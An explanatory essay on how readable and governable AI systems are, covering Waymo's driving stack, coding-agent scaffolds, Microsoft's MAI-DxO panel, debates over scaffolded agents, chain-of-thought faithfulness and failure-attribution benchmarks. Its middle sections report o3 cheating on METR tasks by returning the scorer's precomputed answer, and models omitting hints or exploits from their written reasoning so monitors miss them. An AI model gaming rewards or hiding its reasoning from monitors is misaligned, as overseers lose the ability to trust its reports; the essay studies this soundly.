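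Waymo's main interface still isn't semantically modular. If engineers retrained only the model that processes the sensors, the numbers in its embeddings might change meaning, and the model that proposes paths could use them incorrectly. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) note that neural interfaces may need to be realigned when someone replaces a module. They propose interfaces where every part must pass data in a declared format, which software checks and records. This check would catch a missing speed or an impossible position, but it could miss a false report of an empty road if the report was correctly formatted. The paper presents a design without experiments, so it isn't yet evidence that such interfaces work for something as hard as driving.

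### What the safety record can tell

Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The article also notes that stricter standards would favor Waymo because of its long head start.

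The crash figures support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but they don't show that its architecture is the reason. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Wayve's cars on Uber's London service carry a licensed driver to supervise them, according to IoT Insider. The fleets also drive on different roads. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require running both kinds of software on the same cars and routes.

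Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told the Reuters journalist Shirouzu in July 2026 that neither technology was clearly safer. Wayve argues that hand-written safety logic becomes brittle in situations nobody foresaw. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan, finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Regulators have acted against both kinds of system because of how the cars behaved on the road. In October 2025 the US road safety agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 because they might enter freeway construction zones.

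In November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Two more recalls followed, which cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In August Waymo had cited police hand signals as an example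 of what its vision-language model, the part built with Gemini, helps the car understand.

Waymo's readable intermediate data should help its engineers find the source of these failures. If the logs show that the car detected the cones and closure signs, the fault came later, in choosing the path or checking it. But only Waymo and those it chooses or is obliged to show can inspect the logs. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June over closed freeways, and the problem returned within five months. Readable intermediate data therefore did not ensure a lasting fix, though an end-to-end system might have done no better.

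The California DMV didn't need to locate the faulty component before it restricted Waymo's freeway operations. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department says it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo holds the permit, so the department knew whom to hold responsible. It will lift the restriction once Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

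## What a scaffold lets an overseer see

The parts of a language model's scaffold mostly exchange ordinary text, whereas Waymo's models mostly exchange numbers that people can't read. An overseer can read the scaffold's instructions, the model's stated plan, each command it issues and each result that comes back. This makes the system unusually readable for one built on a large neural network, as long as the text is complete and the reasons the model gives are its real ones.

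### Who decides the next step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a website charge some customers twice. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions and a list of tools for actions such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model replies with a sentence or two about what to do next and a request to search for the word "charge". Ordinary code runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. Next the model might open a file, edit it and run the website's tests. The loop ends when the model replies that the job is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

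*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The model chooses each next step in nine of them. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, code fixes the order of the phases and the model works within each one. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within a stage and code decides which stage comes next. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model only writes the edits.

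A reader of the source code can learn much more about some agents than about others. Agentless runs a fixed pipeline that finds the relevant code, generates 20 candidate fixes by default and picks one by majority vote, so a reader can see what will happen and in what order. For the nine agents that the model steers, a reader can learn from the code only what the agent could do.

OpenAI's Codex CLI rebuilds its list of tools before every call to the model, so the list can change during a run. The model can also request wider permissions partway through a job and start sub-agents, which are copies of the agent with their own tasks. A second language model scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and code blocks any call that scores above 80. An auditor can read this threshold in the code, but the code doesn't show how the second model arrives at a score.

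Memory is easier to inspect. A language model's weights don't change while the agent is running, so whatever the agent carries from one step to the next has to be in the text that the scaffold sends the model. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write notes for future sessions in files that a developer can open. Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in, and scaffolds handle this differently. Aider overwrites older messages in its working history with a summary. OpenHands keeps every event and changes only what it shows the model, so an investigator can still see the original.

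The trace of a run can also mislead a reader who doesn't know how the scaffold works. In one mode, Agentless answers every edit request with "File is successfully edited" but applies the edits later. The model never sees the changed file, although its conversation looks as if the edit had gone through.

Rombaut could study only agents with public source code, which ruled out GitHub Copilot Workspace and the software behind Cursor, among others. A company may find its own scaffold easy to read while its customers can't read it.

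### Five doctors played by one model

The text of a scaffold can be more structured, as in Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes how a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and updates the list after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

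Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient, and another language model with the case file revealed a finding only when the panel asked for it. In results published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually call in specialists for cases as hard as the journal's.

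The 2025 version gives the clearest evidence of how much the panel contributes, because Nori and colleagues also ran the underlying models without it. OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the cases alone and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the diagnostic skill with o3 was therefore already in the network, which nobody can read. The panel had a larger effect on the estimated cost of testing, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Running several panels in parallel and having another panel choose among their answers raised accuracy to 85.5%, a statistically significant gain. Across models from several companies, the average gain was 11 percentage points, and weaker models benefited most.

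One case shows how the panel's text could help a clinician. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total of $795. A clinician reading the text could see when the idea came up and what each test was for, and could object before the next test if a likely disease was missing from the list.

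The clinician couldn't see why the model suggested a toxin. The probabilities are also less reliable than they look, because a language model generates them. MYCIN's certainty factors had serious faults, but anyone could redo the arithmetic.

One model plays all five doctors on the panel, so Dr. Challenger may well have the same blind spots as Dr. Hypothesis. Rombaut makes this point about a coding agent whose author and critic are the same model. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and they attribute the panel's better results to its tracking of hypotheses and the challenger's objections. That is plausible, but the variants they report switch off tests or budgets, not individual roles, so we can't tell whether an objection changed the diagnosis or the model would have reached it anyway.

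### The case for readable steps

People already disagreed in 2023 about whether systems like this are safer than a bare model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, argued that they are. He compared two systems with the same overall ability. One gets it from a scaffold that splits work into steps people can understand, and the other from a larger model that developers train end to end. Christiano thought the more a system relies on the scaffold, the safer it is.

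The argument rests partly on the fact that such an agent's model in effect predicts what a sensible person would do at each step, so a plan that people would find unacceptable should fail at some step. Developers also don't have to reduce the goal to a measurable score. Systems trained on a score often learn to raise it in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

Christiano's other main premise is that a good scaffold lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He expected that the more complex the system developers train end to end, the more likely it is to learn to deceive them. If people design the interfaces between the parts instead of leaving them to training, less of the system's complexity comes from end-to-end training. Splitting up the work also gives people more places to step in.

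All of this depends on people still being able to understand the steps. Christiano said explicitly that the argument had little bearing on agents optimized end to end, so it was not a defense of everything now sold as an agent.

Eric Drexler had made a related proposal in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, budget and running time, rather than one general agent. One service might design a circuit and another test the design, while others develop new services. Drexler accepted that each service might be opaque inside. People would keep control by deciding what each service is for, what information it receives and what happens to its output.

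This approach relies less on readable text than Christiano's version does, since nobody has to believe a service's account of its own reasoning, but it relies more on the boundaries around each service. Most of the coding agents in Rombaut's study are not close to being bounded services, because one model directs the whole job with broad tools. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, has only a command line, but that can do nearly anything on a computer.

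The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini emphasize where an agent keeps its goals. In what they call a language agent, the scaffold stores beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file and has the model act on them, so an overseer can find the agent's goal by reading the file.

They argue that this also avoids familiar failures of training. Researchers once tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can be told to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model won't treat flipping a brick as success. In another experiment, a system that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent told what keys are for should stop when it has enough.

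Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attach numbers to the benefit. They start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of the risk, which has six propositions. Assuming that human-level AI is developed, they take the final four and multiply Carlsmith's probabilities for them to get the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

The factors are, roughly, the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that humanity permanently loses control as a result, and that this is a catastrophe. If language agents cut the first and third by a factor of ten and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.05%. With much milder cuts it is still only 1.9%. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of each cut is a judgment, and these estimates all assume that the stored text controls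 what the agent does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even if the model inside the scaffold had goals of its own, it would have no reason to slant its outputs, because it has no information that they are driving an agent. They add that the model's weights don't change during a run, so any long-term scheme would have to pass through the agent's memory, where people could read it.

### What reinforcement learning changed

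Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to Christiano's argument when it appeared. He doubted that splitting tasks into readable parts helped much even then, and pointed out that Auto-GPT, a popular early scaffold, didn't really work. He thought the quickest way to better agents would be more reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks in complicated environments and reward it for success. The planning would then move into the weights. He called this one of the worst ways AI could develop for anyone who wants to align it, and expected models' written reasoning to become less faithful as the models improved.

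Christiano guessed in reply that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He offered to bet that the gaps would widen between what models can do in a snap judgment, after writing out their reasoning, and with tools.

Habryka was right about the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had produced a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of steps before answering. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers and not grading the individual steps. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, a large gain. Other leading companies also use reinforcement learning, including on tasks where the model works as an agent.

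But R1-Zero's improvement came from longer written reasoning, so Christiano's bet about widening gaps also looks right. The planning has moved partly into the weights and partly into text, and leading models still write reasoning that their developers can read. Users often see less of it. OpenAI, for example, has generally shown them a summary instead of the raw reasoning.

Christiano's expectation about reward hacking has held up less well. In 2023 he thought language-model agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. In June 2025 METR, the evaluation group whose early work he had been defending, reported that o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster, but it wrote code that found and returned the correct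 answer the scoring program had already computed. At the time, o3 was not a substitute for a software professional, since it succeeded only about half the time on tasks that take a professional an hour and a half.

That refutes the forecast, but not necessarily the argument behind it. Christiano had favored rewarding models for steps that people judge to be good, while the industry mostly rewarded results. Nobody has shown whether an equally capable agent trained only on its steps would cheat as much. METR's finding also counts in favor of readable traces, since the scaffold didn't prevent the cheating but did leave a record, and people could read the code to see exactly how the model had cheated.

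Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer about hidden goals is also less convincing now than when they wrote it. A modern scaffold tells the model which tools it has and what they do, and developers train models for that kind of work, so a model has plenty of evidence that its outputs have consequences. Their point about memory is sounder, but it doesn't cover tendencies in the weights, which are present at every call. A model can consistently favor a certain kind of shortcut, or a certain company's products, without storing anything between calls.

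### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A trace combines text from two sources. Code records which tools ran and what they returned, and this record is about as reliable as MYCIN's record of the rules it used. The model writes the reasons for its answer, and the scaffold does not guarantee that these are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of models' explanations by adding a cue to the prompt that could sway the answer, then checking whether the explanations mentioned it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reasoning task. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only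 one of the 426 such explanations the team reviewed mentioned the cue.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried about this. They argued that a scaffold wouldn't give its model biased prompts, and they found that similar prompts didn't mislead GPT-4. The first point is hard to accept for an agent that reads web pages, emails and other people's code, since any of these may contain a biasing suggestion. Newer evidence has weakened the second.

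In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on two reasoning models, with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion. One told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and then gave the answer. The team asked each question with and without the hint, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

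The same team also trained models in settings where they could earn reward by exploiting a planted flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of those settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Overseers therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons to catch reward hacking, and its tool calls and code are a better place to look.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in December 2025 that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. No short text could list everything that influenced a network. But the need to be brief is a weaker excuse for denying that a hint was used, and William Walden reported a month later that reasoning models would do this even when the instructions allowed them to use the hint and asked them about unusual content in the prompt.

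Planted hints may also exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then the same question with the rivers swapped. A model that argues for yes both times can't be giving its real reasons in both answers. They found this kind of rationalizing in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for R1 and only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, even though Claude had mentioned only a quarter of the planted hints. The test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so a model with a consistent bias would pass.

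The best reply to the hint experiments is that a multiple-choice hint is so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write anything down. An earlier Anthropic study, from 2023, measured how much written reasoning matters by comparing a model's answers with and without it. The reasoning changed less than 10% of the answers on three of eight sets of questions, mostly easy science, but more than 60% on algebra word problems. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text is part of the computation and has to contain at least some of the real steps.

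METR tested this idea in August 2025 by making the hints hard to use. For example, a model might have to work through a calculation before it could use the hint. When a hint was too complex to use without written reasoning, the models that used it nearly always showed that reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the same distinction between reasoning that a model needs and reasoning that only justifies an answer it already has. Models can sometimes learn to keep a plan out of the text that a monitor reads, but this also seems to get harder when the task requires a lot of written reasoning.

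Written reasons therefore deserve more trust from an overseer on a long, difficult job than on a quick judgment. This helps with overseeing large coding tasks, but less with the small decisions inside them, such as whether a command is safe to run, because a strong model can make those without writing anything.

An overseer can also check whether an agent's actions match what it wrote, without knowing anything about the network. Rombaut cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel that made this comparison for coding agents. What the agents wrote conflicted with what they did next in only 0.5–4.8% of steps, depending on the agent, but such conflicts were strongly associated with failure.

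When o3 plays the panel in MAI-DxO, it reasons before writing the debate, and OpenAI doesn't reveal that raw reasoning to companies that build on the model. The outcome may therefore be settled before the debate that a clinician reads begins. Microsoft could test whether the debate matters by deleting one of Dr. Challenger's objections, or replacing it with a weaker one, and running the case on from there. If the diagnosis hardly ever changed, that would show the objections had little effect on it. Koh and colleagues applied this test to concept scores for knee X-rays, and a scaffold makes it easy to run because the debate is text that can be edited.

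### Logging a change of course

A scaffold can also record when an agent gives up one theory for another, which a model's own account tends to blur. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, built a module for this purpose and tested it on a puzzle from child psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the agent has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them or just one. In the hardest version, the rule changes without warning partway through, so that the machine needs objects C, D and E instead of A and B together.

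The team compared three agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second also had a chart of four stages (test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses, verify), and code restricted it to the moves between stages shown on the chart. The third added a monitor. After ten steps, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the last five messages and a summary of the exploration so far, and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggest that a rule that used to work no longer does. If the score is 6 or higher, code adds a new stage for investigating the change, notifies the agent and writes a timestamped log entry.

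The chart accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Among runs that went on long enough for the agent to see the new rule in action, the plain model found the rule in 22 of 30, the agent with the chart in 31 of 33, and the agent with both the chart and the monitor in 41 of 43. The monitor helped mainly by stopping the agent from answering too soon. The agent with only the chart gave the old answer right after the rule changed in 14 of 50 runs, compared with 3 of 50 when the monitor was added. The full system cost 30–50% more to run than the plain model.

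In every run where the full agent adapted to a new rule, the monitor had fired first. Alderete and colleagues take this as evidence that the firing is necessary for the agent's success, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the monitor and the main model read the same surprising results. The monitor would tend to fire before a successful change of course even if it had no effect on the model. The plain model also usually adapted without a monitor. The drop from 14 premature answers to 3 is better evidence that the notice affects what the agent does.

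The log is still useful to an auditor. In the plain agent, the change of theory is spread over many messages, so nobody can point to the step where it happened. With the monitor, the log has a single entry with a time, a score and the stage that the code added. Alderete and colleagues, all of the company Amigo AI, imagine a clinical agent reporting that at step 34 it detected a contradiction with a confidence of 8.2 and reassessed its protocol. A hospital could count such entries, compare them with patients' records and ask why there was none in a case that went wrong.

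They say they don't claim that "the architecture makes an opaque system transparent". The entry shows when the agent changed course and what the code did in response. But the 8.2 would come from a language model, and an auditor would find no further steps explaining why it wasn't 5, which would have left the old protocol in place.

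## Tracing a failure to the component that caused it

When the Moorfields eye system failed on scans from a new machine, the developers could tell from its tissue maps which of its two networks was at fault. A scaffold should make this kind of diagnosis routine, because it can record which component acted at each step, what it received and what it produced. If a research agent reports the wrong year for a merger, an investigator can find the step where the wrong year first appeared. A network trained end to end has no such list of steps. Designed structure should therefore help more with failure attribution than with the other four tests of governability.

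Since 2025, researchers have tested failure tracing mainly on multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles work on one task. They give an investigator, usually another language model, the trace of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible and which step was decisive.

### The planner or the checker

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The mistake is decisive when

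$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a planner in a travel-booking system makes up the claim that a museum is open on Mondays. Two steps later, a checker that is meant to catch such errors approves the plan, and the traveler arrives to find the museum closed. Correcting the planner's error would have prevented the failure, and the planner acted before the checker, so under this definition the planner is at fault.

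Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and the plan could still have been corrected until the checker missed the error.

Both definitions are sensible, and a complete trace can't be used to choose between them, because it shows both the invented fact and the missed check. A developer may care more about the checker, since a better one would catch other mistakes too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which analyzes failed debates between agents, gives this view some support by finding that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, not the mistake itself. But someone who wants to know where a false claim came from needs to know about the planner.

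### How often automated investigators are right

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built their benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 systems that answered questions using web searches, files and code. An algorithm had assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and were mostly much longer. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, almost half an hour per run.

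The team then used the language model GPT-4o to trace the failures. It was best at naming the responsible agent when given the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the decisive step when given the log one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step was close to 0%. The results were more useful in aggregate. For Magentic-One, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, which could help a developer decide what to improve but wouldn't settle a dispute about one run.

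Part of the trouble was that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. TraceElephant, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, records both inputs and outputs, along with each system's configuration, for 220 failures from three systems. With all of this, an investigator built on GPT-4o named the right component in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the team hid the inputs and configuration, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. A company that logs only its agents' outputs therefore loses much of the evidence for tracing a failure.

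The higher scores also depended on telling the investigator the correct answer to the task, or which software tests had failed. Without that information, it correctly identified 59.1% of the components and 26.1% of the steps. Early mistakes could be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the investigator located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where a bad plan may not yet have had any visible effect.

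Failures in a long chain of decisions by a language model seem to be hard to diagnose whether the chain comes from one agent or a conversation among several. One of the three systems in TraceElephant, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent whose scaffold has separate functions for planning and using tools. The investigator identified the component responsible in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's 44 failures and the step responsible in 29.6%, compared with about 67% and 31% for each of the two multi-agent systems. The tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.

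By October 2026, scores on Who&When had risen considerably. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace the wrong final answer back through the steps whose results fed into it. They mark where an error entered, where an agent passed it on and where an agent corrected it, and they look separately for loops in which agents retry without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. A language model then judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

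Newer models do about as well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to find the failing step.

| Investigator | Agent, shorter runs | Step, shorter runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
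| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with the method of Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked by Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Even the best of these investigators picks the wrong step in about half of the shorter runs and nearly two-thirds of the longer ones. Zheng and colleagues probably tested only 28 of the longer runs, judging by their percentages, which are all multiples of 1/28, so small differences in that column mean little.

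Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models misidentify the failing step because they lack the information. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out that step from a small open model's internal activity as the model processed the log. On the shorter runs, the probe for Qwen 7B found the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The team then connected the parts of the network that focus on the failing step to the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's score to 30%.

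This suggests that some information about the failing step never reaches the answer. But the probes were trained on labeled runs, and such training can pick up regularities that have little to do with causes. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a program can score using such regularities. The program ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the exact step in 91% of runs into which researchers had deliberately inserted an error, but in only 27% of TraceElephant's natural failures, after training on other runs from that benchmark. Planted errors evidently leave verbal clues that most real ones don't, so a vendor's claim to diagnose agent failures with 90% accuracy means little unless one knows where the failures came from.

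### When experts disagree

An accuracy score is valid only if the labels are correct. Before discussing any cases, the experts who labeled TraceElephant reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones, so the step labels fell slightly short of even the lower standard. The experts later discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, but people can reach agreement through discussion even when a question has more than one good answer.

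Many of these questions probably do. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs in Who&When and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, the blame was shared. For instance, the agent in charge told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

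*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expected them to start with a web search, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges also reached different verdicts, even with identical inputs and definitions.

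In and colleagues conclude that models score low because benchmarks accept only one answer, not because the models lack ability. Ma and colleagues' figures only partly support this. GPT-5 found the labeled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the clear ones, so doubtful labels do lower the scores. But it still missed the labeled step in about half of the clear cases.

When used to hold people accountable, a claim such as "the planner caused the failure" is closer to an accident inquiry's finding than to a measurement. Investigators can still reach a fair finding, but they have to state which definition of cause they used and let the people they blame contest it. Sometimes they will find no faulty component, because the failure came from the way sound components were combined.

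### What kind of failure it was

People seem to agree more easily on what went wrong than on where. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read traces from popular multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Once they had refined the definitions together, their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 again means perfect agreement. A language model then applied most of the labels to a collection of 1,642 traces. The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

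- System design accounts for about 44% of the failures. Examples are agents that ignore the task's requirements, repeat steps or don't recognize when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%, as when one agent withholds information or ignores what another has told it.
- Poor verification accounts for about 24%, including checks that nobody made and checks that passed a wrong result.

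The large share of failures under system design is encouraging for advocates of readable structure, because developers can read and rewrite role descriptions and stopping rules. But the categories describe symptoms, so an agent that keeps repeating a step counts under system design even if the repetition comes from the model itself and no change to the instructions would fix it.

The scaffold's own code can also fail, which neither this taxonomy nor the Who&When labels allow for. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the Who&When logs for error messages. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts who labelled those runs mostly blamed one of the other agents. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier,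 but a developer who relied on the label would not learn about the crash. However, an ordinary text search was enough to find the crashes, as one would hope when the failure is in code that people wrote.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 95 failed runs in full. It typically placed the original error less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, it found evidence against the error in the trace before the end, and in most of those no agent acted on that evidence. Human experts didn't check every judgment, so the percentages are rough. If they are approximately right, many of these failures were detectable in time to correct them.

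### Running the failure again

Anyone who labels the cause of a failure from a finished trace is guessing what would have happened if one step had gone differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this method can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. It proposes restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the same agent continue.

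Chen and colleagues ran a short version of this test. They took up to three suspected steps per run, changed the input to each and watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed accuracy in identifying the component. They didn't continue the runs to the end, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so fixing one step might not make the run succeed.

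Ma and colleagues did let the runs continue. Their program edits a plan or an instruction at the suspected point and checks whether the task then succeeds or at least gets further. The edits rescued 18% of failed Magentic-One runs on one set of tasks and 28% on another. They also confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the program's hypotheses about the cause, depending on the tasks, and left the rest undecided. Sometimes several edits could each rescue the same run, so a successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause. A language model may also answer differently the second time, so one success after an edit could be luck.

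Investigators also can't always run the test. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. To prevent this from doing harm, an investigator would need a safe copy of everything the agent could affect, which is hard to set up for a bank, though easy for a benchmark.

A trace still gives an investigator much more to work with than a network's weights alone. On the longer Who&When runs, GPT-4o picked the exact step labeled as the error only about 4% of the time when it received the whole log, but 43% of its guesses were within five steps of it. A guess that close helps little in a short run but saves considerable searching in a run of 100 steps. Nothing comparable exists for weights, and even the circuits in OpenAI's small sparse networks took a long time to work out by hand.

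But identifying the agent that failed explains less than identifying a broken part in a machine. In the 126 runs with automatically assembled teams, every agent used GPT-4o, so the agent that made the mistake and the agents that overlooked it had the same weights but different prompts. A developer can use attribution to choose which prompt to edit first, but still won't know why the model invented a fact in response to that prompt. The model's own explanation may not accurately describe what caused the error, so the developer has to edit the prompt and test the system again.

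## What fixed rules around learned components can guarantee

Developers may be able to stop a model's mistake from doing damage even if they can't find out why the model made it. If a model recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, for example, ordinary code that compares every dose with a maximum would block the order before it reached the pharmacy, whatever reasoning produced it. The pneumonia program in Beijing had no such check, only rules in a prompt, which a language model can disregard. Alglave therefore wants agents to have not only prompts but also limits that the architecture enforces.

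### What four common mechanisms guarantee

Permissions, spending caps, required approvals and protected logs are ordinary software that engineers used long before language models existed. Each guarantees something quite narrow.

| Mechanism | What the code does | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Refuses any action that isn't on the agent's list | The agent performs no unlisted action through that system | Whether a listed action is wise |
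| Spending cap | Refuses a payment that would take the total over the limit | The recorded total stays within the limit | Whether the purchases are worth making |
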